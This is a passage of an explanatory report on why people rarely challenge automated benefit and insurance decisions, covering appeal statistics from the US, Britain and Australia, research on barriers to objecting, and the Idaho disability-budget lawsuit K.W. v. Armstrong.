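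The case began in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed but dismissed most of the others (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). A March 2026 ruling granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents, at least partly, in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Since the plaintiffs filed the amended complaint in April 2024, three more of the patients it names have died, and their estates have taken over their claims.

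### Disability benefits in Britain and Australia

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps disabled people in England and Wales with the extra costs of disability. People make almost all the decisions. A health professional assesses the claimant, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides the claim. The process comes closest to automation when a claimant misses the deadline for returning the form about her disability. The department can then refuse the claim without assessing her, unless it has identified her as someone with additional support needs.

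DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks 3.6 million initial decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants asked the department to reconsider 20 percent of them, and 16 percent of completed reconsiderations changed the award. Claimants appealed 7 percent of the initial decisions to a tribunal, which found for the claimant in 65 percent of the cases it heard. Those wins were 3 percent of all initial decisions. The share of decisions changed rises to roughly 7 percent when successful reconsiderations and appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing are included. Unlike the American figures, the 3.6 million decisions include awards as well as refusals, so many of these people had little to object to.

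Claimants must go through reconsideration before they can appeal, and many drop out before appealing. Of every 100 completed reconsiderations, 84 leave the award unchanged and only 34 lead to an appeal. So at least 50 of those 84 claimants had not appealed when DWP compiled the figures. Some will have had weak cases. Others may have been worn out, or put off by the wait. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reported 99,000 benefit appeals in the queue.

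A 2019 change at DWP suggests that the success rate depends on officials as much as on claimants. Staff began contacting some claimants during reconsiderations, by phone or in writing, to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January to 39 percent in December. DWP links the rise to the new approach, but there was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. If DWP is right, claimants' chances improved by more than two-thirds without their having to argue their cases any better. The rate has since fallen back, and averaged 28 percent in the five years to April 2026.

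The appeal figures also leave out the claimants who may have had the most trouble with the process. They start with claims that were assessed, but 16 percent of new claims in the same five years were never assessed, because DWP refused them beforehand, the claimant missed the assessment, or the claimant withdrew. Someone in a mental health crisis who leaves the form unopened would be in this group. The release has only limited evidence of what happens when people challenge such refusals. In 2021, after a change in the time allowed for returning forms, more people asked DWP to reconsider automatic refusals, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose sharply that July. It looks as though DWP reversed many of these refusals when it reconsidered them.

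Scotland has replaced Personal Independence Payment (PIP) with its own benefit, Adult Disability Payment, and claimants there are less likely to have a decision reconsidered than PIP claimants are. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) set out to explain the difference. The difference alone is not enough to tell which system leaves more errors uncorrected.

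Australia's figures come from the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the NDIS and has not yet started using computed budgets. Its *NDIS Quarterly Report* (2026) for April to June shows that 12.3 percent of the changes made to participants' plans in late 2025 led to a request for internal review. Of those reviews, 18.1 percent led to a tribunal case, which is about one in every 45 plan changes. The agency closed 11,886 internal reviews in the June quarter and changed the decision in 3,047 of them (26 percent), typically because the participant had supplied new evidence. It finished only 48 percent of reviews within the 60 days it promises.

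| Programme | Starting number | Challenged | Changed, of those challenged | Changed, of the starting number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million refusals | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 85 million denied claims | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
| PIP reconsideration, 2021–25 | 3.6 million decisions | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| PIP tribunal, 2021–25 | 3.6 million decisions | 7% | 65% of cases heard | 3% |
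| NDIS internal review, 2025–26 | 58,000 plan changes | 12.3% | 26% | 3% |

The NDIS row combines two quarters, and its success rate covers reviews of all kinds. The last three rows have very different success rates, but in each, objections changed about 3 percent of decisions.

An overturn rate for the Australian tribunal would be hard to calculate. Of the 2,303 cases that closed in the June quarter, about 67 percent ended in an agreement, 19 percent in withdrawal by the participant, and 10 percent in dismissal by the tribunal. The quarterly report does not show what participants gained from the agreements. Only 3 percent, or about 70 cases, ended with a decision after a full hearing. The argument that one successful appeal can fix a rule for everybody therefore applies to few of these cases.

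Complaints and appeals can also move in opposite directions. Between the June quarters of 2024 and 2026, participants' complaints to the NDIA fell from 20,224 to 10,867, while new tribunal cases rose from 1,171 to 2,522. Taken separately, the two counts suggest opposite conclusions about whether the agency was treating people better. The agency now answers complaints faster, which may explain part of the fall in complaints.

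The NDIA has run more than 3,000 simulated assessments to prepare for the computed budgets due in April 2027, according to its *Quarterly Report Q1 2026–27* (2026). The Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS Insights 2025-26* explains that one reason for the change is that people with more resources may be better at proving their needs under the present system. If so, the inequality starts before anyone objects, and a standard assessment could reduce it. Comparing reviews from before and after April 2027 would help show how computed budgets affect objections, although the other rule changes of 2026 will make their effect harder to isolate.

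### Who appeals

None of these releases breaks down appeals by language, income or whether the person had a representative. The Medicare Advantage data combine everyone covered by an insurer's contract, which usually includes several plans. A pilot is now collecting figures for each plan and type of service, and officials expect to extend it to all plans in 2027. Marketplace insurers will soon report behavioural health denials separately, which may help show how people with mental illness fare, but not which of them appealed.

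The NDIA classifies tribunal cases by the kind of support in dispute, such as assistive technology, but its account of reviews and appeals does not break them down by type of disability. It also does not compare participants who had a lawyer with those who did not, even though the government pays for some of the lawyers. National Legal Aid's *More support for people appealing decisions about the National Disability Insurance Scheme* (2026) reports that the government has committed a further $14.7 million over two years to legal help with NDIS appeals.

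PIP statistics come closest to what is needed. DWP's online data tool breaks down results after an assessment by age, sex and main disabling condition, so a researcher could compare how often people with learning disabilities and people with arthritis challenge a decision. DWP's own commentary breaks down awards and reviews by condition. It shows that 24 percent of people with psychiatric disorders lost some or all of their award at a planned review, against 16 percent of people with general musculoskeletal disease. It doesn't cover appeals, so it doesn't show whether the first group challenged those losses as often as the second. Condition is also a rough guide to a person's capacity to contest a decision, because DWP records only the main one. A woman with severe arthritis and early dementia may appear in the data as someone with arthritis.

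In KFF's 2023 survey of insured Americans, 40 percent believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 percent were unsure, and 9 percent thought they had no such right. People on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, were more likely to know of the right (45 percent) than people with marketplace plans (34 percent), but less likely than people on Medicare (58 percent). Only one in ten respondents who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

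Property tax offers a better-measured comparison. American counties use statistical software to value homes for tax, and owners who think the value is too high can appeal. Sale prices provide a check on the valuations whether or not anyone appeals, and benefits data lack such a check. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic homeowners carried a higher tax burden than white homeowners for the same public services. Appeals did not even this out. In Cook County, Illinois, minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically got a smaller reduction when they won.

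Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020), in *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, studied why households protest, partly through a field experiment in Dallas County, Texas. They found that the decision depended strongly on how much a household expected to save and how hard it was to file. This suggests that simpler filing would lead to more protests, at least from people who can read a letter and act on it. Homeowners are on average better able to do that than people who rely on disability benefits. Race is also not a measure of capacity to contest. The Cook County result is still relevant because it shows that computed decisions were corrected unequally in a setting where researchers could also measure the errors.

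### What a low appeal rate can mean

People may not appeal because they think the decision is fair, don't know they can appeal, are unable to, or have no need to because a hospital resubmitted the claim. All four count as "not appealed", so the total doesn't establish that people are satisfied, though an agency that wants to believe its decisions are good can read it that way. Nor does it prove, as the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case claimed, that an insurer was relying on people's weakness.

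A survey can distinguish fairly well between people who accepted a decision and people who did not know they could appeal, but it is likely to miss those who are too ill to answer or have died. According to the complaint, Lokken and another patient died while their appeals were pending. Finding out whether unappealed decisions were right requires re-examining a sample of them, as American health inspectors have done with insurers' denials.

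It should be easier to find out whether people who are less able to contest decisions appeal less often, because agencies already hold some of the information. DWP identifies claimants with additional support needs before it decides whether to refuse them for not returning a form, but the breakdowns it lists for its PIP statistics do not include that group. The NDIA knows which participants have a nominee to act for them. Either agency could publish appeal and overturn rates for these groups without collecting new information from anyone.

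## Interviews and experiments on why people do not object

Researchers have studied why people do not object by interviewing people about decisions they received and by running experiments with hypothetical decisions. Separate appeal figures for claimants with support needs would show whether they object less often than other people, but not why.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) describe how an injury turns into a dispute. A person first recognises that something has harmed her (naming). She then holds somebody responsible and believes that something could be done about it (blaming). Next, she tells whoever she holds responsible and asks for a remedy (claiming). A dispute begins once the other side rejects the claim, and a delay counts as a rejection if she takes it for one.

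Their main example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. The workers long assumed that anyone would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem. Similarly, an older woman who loses two home visits a week could blame her missed meals on her age and never connect them with a letter about a funding level.

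Felstiner and colleagues suspected that naming matters more than any later step, but admitted it is hard to study because asking people about an injury can make them notice it. They suggested a way around this. Suppose 30 percent of people exposed to some dose of radiation will develop cancer, but only 10 percent know they are ill. If the 10 percent have had more schooling than the rest, and schooling doesn't affect who develops cancer, then schooling probably helps people notice. Researchers could do the same with benefits decisions already known to be wrong, by comparing the people who noticed the error with those who didn't.

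People who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do. Assessment software makes it easy for people to blame themselves wrongly, because it works from their own answers. Someone who gave a proud or confused answer may decide that a low budget is her own fault, even if the assessor should have checked.

Shame can keep people quiet as well. A woman described on Chicago television winning damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories.

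Some people give up at the last step because an adviser tells them to. Felstiner and colleagues cite a 1979 study of American lawyers who handled complaints about faulty products. The lawyers typically persuaded clients that the grievance was not serious, had no remedy or wasn't worth pursuing.

The three steps also give a reason to doubt some popular reforms. Free legal help and simpler courts help people who already have a dispute. If poverty or poor schooling has stopped others from naming the injury or blaming anyone, these reforms may widen the gap between the two groups. Felstiner and colleagues suspected this but did not test it. Their suspicion is plausible, though a lawyer who visits people at home might reach them before they have a dispute.

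Later researchers have used the framework heavily and made it less rigid. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that apply or cite the framework, describes the original sequence as linear and gives more weight to a person's surroundings, including the people she discusses the problem with.

### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

A person can recognise an error, blame the agency and still not claim, because claiming takes work. In *Administrative Burden*, Herd and Moynihan (2018) divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning costs (such as finding out which rules apply), compliance costs (such as forms and travel) and psychological costs (such as stress and stigma). Someone who objects to a benefit decision has usually faced all three once already, when she applied.

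Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, argue that dealing with administrative burdens draws on executive functions, the mental abilities people use to plan, keep information in mind and ignore distractions. Poverty, pain, mental illness and cognitive decline in old age can all weaken these abilities. They are also common reasons for needing the state's help, so the people who most need a benefit are often the least able to cope with claiming it. The argument is about dealing with the state in general, but an appeal involves deadlines and evidence, and demands at least as much planning as an application.

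*Why Knowing What to Do Is Not Enough*, a 2017 report by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government, draws a related distinction between knowing what to do and doing it. Knowing what to do takes intelligence and information, but people must also open the envelope, make a plan and keep to it after a setback. Well-educated people can lose the ability to do these things during a divorce, an illness or a spell of debt, so the council did not treat this as a problem only for a small vulnerable group.

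The distinction matters for automated decisions because many proposals would give people a better explanation. An explanation adds to what a person knows, but it does not help someone who has not opened the letter, and it helps little if someone understands the error but cannot bring themselves to phone.

### Housing applicants near Chennai and Boston

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes these obstacles in detail. It draws on interviews in 2023 with 29 people near Chennai in India and 15 in two cities near Boston. Of these 44 people, 26 were applicants, and the rest were officials or people who help applicants, such as lawyers and case managers. The Indian applicants, members of the Indigenous Irula community, wanted land deeds so that they could build homes. The American applicants were trying to get or keep public housing or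 rent vouchers. Officials made these decisions without algorithms, but the researchers chose housing partly because developers are building software to allocate it.

Some people did not know there was anything to contest. Near Boston, applicants could wait years for housing and then typically had ten days to answer a letter. One woman had checked on her application regularly for about a decade when she learned during a visit that her name was no longer on the list. Staff told her to reapply. The housing authority sent its letters by certified mail, which requires a signature on delivery. Even so, few people responded to letters offering a chance to contest a likely refusal, and an official wondered whether they had received them.

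Another member of staff waited a couple of extra days before sending a refusal to someone whose address was a homeless shelter. If she knew from meeting an applicant that he did not speak English, she added a Google Translate version of the letter. These kindnesses depended on what she happened to know. A system that sends letters automatically will not do either unless someone writes them into its rules.

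Fear took different forms in the two countries. The authority had refused a request for priority from a woman from El Salvador, who said that as an immigrant she was grateful to be in the United States and did not like to "stir up trouble". She appealed with her case manager's help and won, but she still did not understand the refusal and insisted that she would not appeal again. Appeal statistics would count her as a successful appellant without showing her confusion or her unwillingness to appeal again.

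In India, residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the queue for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. The Irula applicants were still willing to object, particularly as a group. Several families would sign a letter together, and when petitions failed they sometimes held a sit-in at the district office. One group of women could not get widows' benefits because their husbands had disappeared and they had no death certificates. Officials had refused them repeatedly but relented at once when the women arrived together and attracted the press.

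The effort was also greater in India. Applicants lost wages, travelled long distances and paid for photocopies, and officials might then claim that the application had never arrived. Coordinators from a local charity kept copies and asked officials to sign and date them at every follow-up visit, which could be every week or two.

Many applicants doubted that anyone would listen. Women in one Indian village said that "unlike people who have studied, we can't speak well or courageously". A housing authority near Boston twice told one applicant that she had not answered its request for information. The second time, she brought in lawyers, city councillors and news channels. She felt that officials ignored people from communities of colour until someone of higher standing could cause trouble.

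A lawyer gave these doubts some support, saying that people at a hearing may presume that a tenant has a reason to misrepresent the facts and that the authority has none. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance of objecting did not depend on the chance of winning. But if people have a fair idea of how hearings treat applicants like them, poor odds of winning will also reduce the number who object, making the number of objections an even worse guide to how many people were wronged.

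The same lawyer described tenants who came to a hearing about losing their housing and said "gee, I'm really sorry, it won't happen again". Their apology accepts the authority's account of events at the last point when blaming themselves could do harm. He would instead explain that his client was in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor would review her medication. Another lawyer said applicants often had a good legal defence without knowing it. Agencies are not supposed to insist on a phrase like "reasonable accommodation", the legal term for adjusting a rule for a disabled person, but applicants who don't use the right terms may get no help.

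The researchers mention cognitive impairment as one reason people might see an appeal as risky or fail to see its value, but they do not describe any of the applicants as having a cognitive disability. A case manager said that clients with such impairments misunderstood questions at hearings and answered no when they needed to say yes, even after preparation. She sometimes asked a friend the client trusted to explain why an appeal was worth making. This is one professional's account, and a person with an impairment might give other reasons for those answers, such as how the questions were asked.

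Nearly everyone in the study had also found some help. A charity introduced the Indian applicants, and lawyers and case managers helped recruit the American ones, although the researchers also put up flyers. An employee of the charity translated from Tamil, which may have discouraged applicants from criticizing the charity. The finding that helpers make objections possible therefore rests on a sample that helpers largely chose. The reasons participants gave for being reluctant to object are more convincing, because even people who had help gave them.

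### Studies of automated decisions

People may find it harder to blame anyone for a decision when software makes it. Karusala and colleagues cite research on people in vulnerable positions who were subject to AI decisions about loans, jobs and medical diagnoses. Feelings of indebtedness and belief in the AI's authority were more prominent among them than scepticism or a sense of injustice. Borrowers who are grateful to get a loan at all are unlikely to complain about its terms.

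Landlords near Boston used an algorithmic screening tool that turned down applicants, including some with rent vouchers, for no apparent reason. A lawyer preparing a case against the tool worked with housing charities to find people it had rejected and help them deal with the refusal.

According to Karusala and colleagues, earlier studies by Lyons and others found that people like human review because it offers more room for dialogue and influence. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) used an online study to test the explanation that people want control over the process because it improves their chances, and that a human reviewer looks easier to influence than an algorithm. As they expected, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for a human reviewer.

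The study measured people's preferences and did not follow them through a real appeal. But if people act on such preferences, an agency that provides human review only on request will provide it more often to those who like to be in control, whether or not the decisions about them are worse, and people who have learned to leave official matters to others may never ask for it.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a choice experiment. Participants compare two imaginary hiring systems, eight times over. The systems vary in six respects:

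- how much of the decision a human makes;
- the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 percent);
- whether applicants receive a meaningful explanation;
- whether they can ask for a human from the start;
- whether a human will look again after a rejection;
- whether an independent auditor has checked for bias.

This design is good at separating how much people value an appeal from how much they value accuracy, because the features vary independently. It cannot show whether a rejected applicant would use the appeal. Each participant has 96 entries to read and weigh, so a person who struggles with a decision letter would probably struggle with the experiment too.

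Interviews can be easier to take part in, but it still matters who the researchers invite. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people about software that detects illegal holiday rentals. All had rented out their homes, and their knowledge of AI varied. They are reasonable people to ask about that software, but their answers are much less useful as a guide to what a person with dementia needs when she loses her care.

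In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) instead designed for helpers, using three stages of participatory design to develop an interface that helps social counsellors understand and challenge a welfare fraud detection system. This fits the experience of the woman from El Salvador, who won because her case manager understood the refusal, even though she herself did not. Such an interface could spare a claimant much of the work of identifying the error, provided that she reaches a counsellor.

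None of these studies focuses on people with cognitive disabilities. The findings about trust in computers and the wish for a human reviewer may also apply to them, but this is a guess.

### Who brings public challenges

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 cases from around the world in which people did object, ranging from lawsuits over care budgets to protests against data centres. It records who made each challenge and how the institution responded.

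Affected individuals acted alone in only two of the 43 cases. In 24, they acted alongside public-interest groups, unions, professional bodies or regulators, and in the other 17, these organisations acted without them. These counts are approximate because the researchers' detailed write-ups of two cases list different challengers from their main table. Following the write-ups would change the totals to 3, 24 and 16. The researchers also classify a lone hunger striker outside the AI company Anthropic as a public-interest group.

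One of the two individuals was Jake Moffatt, who won compensation at a Canadian tribunal after Air Canada refused to honour a fare adjustment that its chatbot had promised. The other, Shannon Carpenter, sued McDonald's for allegedly recording customers' voiceprints without consent at its drive-throughs. He brought the case as a class action, on behalf of other customers as well as himself, and the parties agreed to drop it in 2023.

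Six of the cases concern welfare benefits or payment for care, and in all six the affected people had an organisation or regulator on their side. In Arkansas, for example, legal aid groups joined disabled people in suing over software that sharply cut their hours of help at home. This pattern could arise because people who depend on benefits rarely manage a public fight by themselves, or because journalists and researchers only notice such cases once an organisation takes them up.

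The institutions mostly pushed back, often in several ways at once:

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the software | 20 | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Withholding information | 16 | Houston's school district treated its teacher-scoring method as a trade secret |
| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | A leader of an eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
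| Denying responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Restricting challenges | 9 | São Paulo claimed that data protection law did not cover its metro's facial recognition |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | 5 | Amazon appealed against a fine for monitoring workers and carried on meanwhile |

These are minimum figures. Pi and colleagues also describe Arkansas as making exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting wider changes, and as arguing that people had to exhaust its internal remedies before going to court. Their coding of the Arkansas case includes neither response. (The state's supreme court rejected the argument about internal remedies.)

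Several of these responses could stop a less determined person at one of the steps Felstiner and colleagues described. If an official insists that nothing serious happened, she may doubt that she was harmed. If a software vendor says that only the employers using its product are responsible, as Workday did when job applicants accused it of discrimination, she may be unsure whom to blame. Without access to the method, she may have no evidence for a claim.

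Persistence matters too, because although 13 of the 43 cases ended in the year they began, those about benefits and care took between three and more than 14 years, and some are still going. In one of the quick cases, hospital doctors at Stanford University got a vaccine-allocation algorithm withdrawn within days, after it had left frontline staff out of the first round. Pi and colleagues attribute the quick results to obvious harm, a clear culprit and a cheap alternative to the software. The doctors also had colleagues, a common employer and public attention, none of which a person receiving care at home can count on.

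The collection cannot be used to measure how often people stay silent. The researchers searched an incident database for words such as "lawsuit", "protest" and "petition", added cases from earlier studies and the news, and stopped when new cases added nothing new. They required every case to have a challenger, so the collection leaves out someone who lost hours of care and blamed herself, as well as almost everyone who made an ordinary appeal. Patients and their representatives appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, so two solo challenges out of 43 are weak evidence of how often people object by themselves. The count is better evidence about disputes that reach the public, where individuals seldom make much progress without an organisation's support.

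## The court record on Idaho's disability budget software

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the state in 2012 on behalf of adults with developmental disabilities whose budgets for support at home had fallen. These adults could hardly have fought the case alone. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that the lawsuit alleged the state had cut budgets by up to 40 percent and refused to disclose the formula, which it called a trade secret. Officials had to answer questions under oath about how often the software was wrong and who helped people object to it. Many of their answers appear in the main ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016).

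### From an assessor's answers to a budget

The people in the case qualified for a place in an institution but chose to live at home or elsewhere in the community. Medicaid pays for their support. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sets an annual budget for each of the roughly 3,600 participants, who must plan their services within it.

An assessor working for a contractor visits the participant and a "respondent", typically a guardian or relative, and looks at medical records. She fills in a form of about six pages by hand and copies the answers into a computer. She rates toileting, for example, as "independent", "supervision", "assistance" or "total support", and the software attaches a dollar amount to her choice.

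The calculation starts from a figure called the constant and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94. It then adjusted the total for the other answers and exported the final budget into a letter to her.

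Some of the inputs came from a separate booklet of about 20 pages, the Scales of Independent Behavior–Revised. The assessor rated how well the person performed tasks such as copying a circle or asking for food to be passed, then transferred the scores to worksheets and added them up by hand. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but could not copy them, and the department kept the booklet out of appeal hearings because its publisher feared lost sales and people preparing for the test. As a result, participants who thought the assessor had rated their abilities too high could not show the hearing officer which ratings they disputed.

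### A tool nobody tested

The department built the software from the records of 3,512 participants for 2009 and 2010. Staff discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, 243 had obviously incomplete payment totals, and one showed a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical program, which could use only 733. Nobody found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the unusable records lacked crucial assessment answers.

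The department argued that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if the missing people differ from the rest. The department's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell had far too few records for its size, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. Judge B. Lynn Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had noticed.

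Officials did not claim that the software was accurate for everyone. A programme manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants might need more than it gave them, and the analyst put the share with inadequate budgets at up to 10 percent. In a scheme of 3,600 people, those estimates would be about 540 people and up to 360. The department replied that participants on average spent less than their budgets allowed. The judge accepted that this might be true, but hundreds of people could still have too little.

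Both percentages were estimates, because the department had never checked how many budgets were too low or whether the software was cutting some of them arbitrarily. It knew the tool needed recalibrating every year but had not done it. Staff checked complaints to see whether the results had been accurate, though the programme manager admitted that this was not "a real good process". She also testified that the department had always meant to test the tool regularly, but that its lawyers had advised it to stop any testing or improvement during the lawsuit.

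For a time, participants could ask a person to reconsider the software's figure, and 62 percent of the budgets reconsidered rose. Like the insurers' reversal rates, this percentage covers only the cases that someone challenged, so it is compatible with the officials' lower estimates. If a fifth of participants had asked for reconsideration, for example, about 12 percent of all budgets would have risen. Idaho then abolished reconsideration, which left people with a harder appeal.

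### Who could appeal

An appeal began with one of two programme managers reviewing the file. She could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. The state legislature had set that standard in 2011, but neither it nor the department had defined it, so the manager used her own judgment. She wanted documents about the participant, such as a psychological evaluation or a physician's report. If she refused, the participant learned of the refusal but not the reasons. A hearing officer could later uphold a decision or send it back, but could not change the budget.

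The manager, Jean Christensen, was asked how people with developmental disabilities were supposed to manage this. She said the department did not expect them to read the notices alone, and that they had guardians, planning teams and plan developers to help. But in March 2015 almost 39 percent of participants had no guardian or conservator, and 859 of those people did not live with a close relative either.

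Service coordinators, who arrange a participant's services, were the obvious people to object on a participant's behalf. Idaho's rules once provided for paying them to advocate for a participant's unmet needs, but the department deleted that wording in 2009. When a lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure that appeals got filed for someone who had no family, guardian or advocate, and whose plan developer did not want to work unpaid, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

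Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, described what a hearing requires. A helper spends hours gathering documents, persuades care providers to testify, works out what each piece of evidence is for, and brings everyone together to prepare. The hearing usually takes two to four hours, and losing means more paperwork for the next stage. Klossner said none of her clients could do this without a lot of help. Most could not read the notice, and almost none could fill in and send a hearing request. Guardians and relatives struggled too, and other coordinators called her for advice.

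Klossner was one witness speaking about her own clients, but her account is credible because Christensen, on the other side, also assumed that participants needed help. They disagreed about whether that help existed. The department had no arrangement to ensure that participants got it, so a participant's ability to contest a budget could depend on whether her coordinator was willing to give up several evenings to help.

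### From *Goldberg* and *Mathews* to a required helper

The US Constitution bars a state from taking a person's property without due process of law. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that Idaho's participants had a property interest in their benefits, so the state needed a fair procedure for cutting them. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that includes timely notice of the reasons and an effective chance to dispute the evidence. *Mathews v. Eldridge* provides the balancing test for how much procedure is due, and also requires a hearing "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner".

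Judge Winmill applied this test first to the undefined "health and safety" standard. Losing support is serious, and an unwritten standard makes mistakes likely. Drafting a definition would cost money, but clearer hearings would save some of it. Turning to the secret booklet, he similarly gave the publisher's possible losses less weight than the risk of a wrong cut, especially since the department could release just the scoring pages and worksheets under a protective order.

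He also rejected, for the third time, the department's notice of a budget cut. This version had a box for changes that the assessor had "observed or verified". If someone told an assessor that a man had become better at dressing himself, she could tick the box without naming her source, and the man would not know what to dispute.

A better notice is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. On this point the judge relied on a footnote in *Goldberg*, according to which few dependent people have the "security, awareness, tenacity, and ability" to pursue an appeal. He also cited two lower-court rulings. One, from New York in 2005, required an agency to reach out to a suitable representative before holding a hearing and deciding against the person. In the other, from 1988, the court warned against assuming that a volunteer would keep pursuing a medically impaired person's claim.

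The judge concluded that the department must receive a competent person's commitment to help the person affected before it starts the informal review or takes any action to confirm a budget cut. The helper can be a relative, guardian or volunteer, and does not have to be a lawyer.

When errors are corrected only after someone complains, a budget cut stands if nobody objects. But under Judge Winmill's order, the department may not confirm a participant's cut if it cannot find anyone to assist her. This gives the department a reason to look for a helper or pay one.

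Under *Mathews*, courts consider what a safeguard would cost the government. The judge did not estimate the cost of finding a helper for everyone, although he recognised that few people might commit to the work without pay. He also did not decide whether a helper had to be independent of the department, which was later disputed. The order is a trial court's ruling, so it does not bind courts in other states.

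The judge ordered the department to submit four plans within 90 days: to let participants see and use the booklet, to secure a representative for each participant, to define "health and safety", and to improve the budget tool and test it regularly. He did not order larger budgets. The plaintiffs had argued that any cut to services for budgetary reasons would put them at serious risk of ending up in an institution. He held that this depended on each person's circumstances, and that the state did not have to ignore its budget limits.

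### What a lawsuit can establish

Much of this information would probably never have come out without the case, because an agency has little reason to publicise faulty data or the lack of a plan for people without helpers. When officials admit such failings under oath, against their employer's interest, that is strong evidence that the failings were real.

The court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234.26 for about four years of work and described their investigation of the budget tool as crucial. That is about $111 for each of 3,600 participants. No single participant's budget dispute would have justified the expense. Citron identified this problem with weighing safeguards one claim at a time.

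Similarly, in the Arkansas case over home-care hours, legal aid lawyers exposed coding errors in the software. The best-documented faults in Idaho were in the data and the lack of testing, rather than the code. In either state, a participant of any ability could have read her letter many times without discovering these faults. She needed someone who could demand the underlying material and understand it.

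Neither lawsuit can show how common such faults are. Nobody in Idaho re-examined a random sample of budgets, and the parties chose the witnesses. The judge ruled without a trial. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, but he told the parties to agree on a plan instead of hearing the experts out.

The court also had no figures comparing the appeals of people with and without a helper. The 859 participants with neither a guardian nor a close relative at home were plainly at a disadvantage, but some of them had good coordinators, and some people with guardians may have had nobody willing to spend hours on an appeal. The court established that many participants could not manage the process, but not how many more errors went uncorrected for them than for others.

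### Paid helpers and frozen budgets

The parties settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare agreed to build a new budget tool with an outside expert. Until the new system is ready, each participant's budget stays at the highest level they have received since 1 July 2011, according to the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*. National Law Review reports that the original court order against the cuts had already restored about $30 million a year in assistance.

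The freeze is probably the most valuable result of the case for people who cannot object, because they benefit from it without having to do anything. It gives less help to someone who joined the scheme in 2018, because they have no budget from before the faulty tool to fall back on, and to someone whose needs have grown, because they must still ask for more.

Medicaid agreed to pay coordinators and support brokers, who help participants manage their own services, for work on budget appeals once they had taken a training course. It also paid the plaintiffs' lawyers to run the course, and anyone with a question about an appeal could contact a hotline. The payments to coordinators and brokers address the problem of unpaid helpers that Christensen and Klossner had described.

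This arrangement is still weaker than the one the judge described in 2016. The department's website says people who disagree with their budget can choose to have help, and the settlement called for budget notices to address whether a participant wants it. A participant therefore has to understand the notice, or have someone explain it, before she gets a helper who could explain it to her. With opt-out advocacy, a helper would contact her first.

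In 2022 the department proposed to change this. ACLU of Idaho's *New Suitable Representative Plan Q&A* warned participants that Medicaid would take over the training and hold it only online, that coordinators and brokers might no longer be paid for appeals, and that the hotline might stop answering questions about appeals. People who could not find a representative might be assigned a Medicaid employee instead.

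A department employee could know the rules well and might be easier to find than a volunteer. But she would be helping someone challenge her own employer's decision, so she would not be an independent advocate. The 2016 order required competence but did not mention independence, so the department could argue that its plan complied. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents*, the plan was available only in English, and so were the draft budget notices, as far as the ACLU knew.

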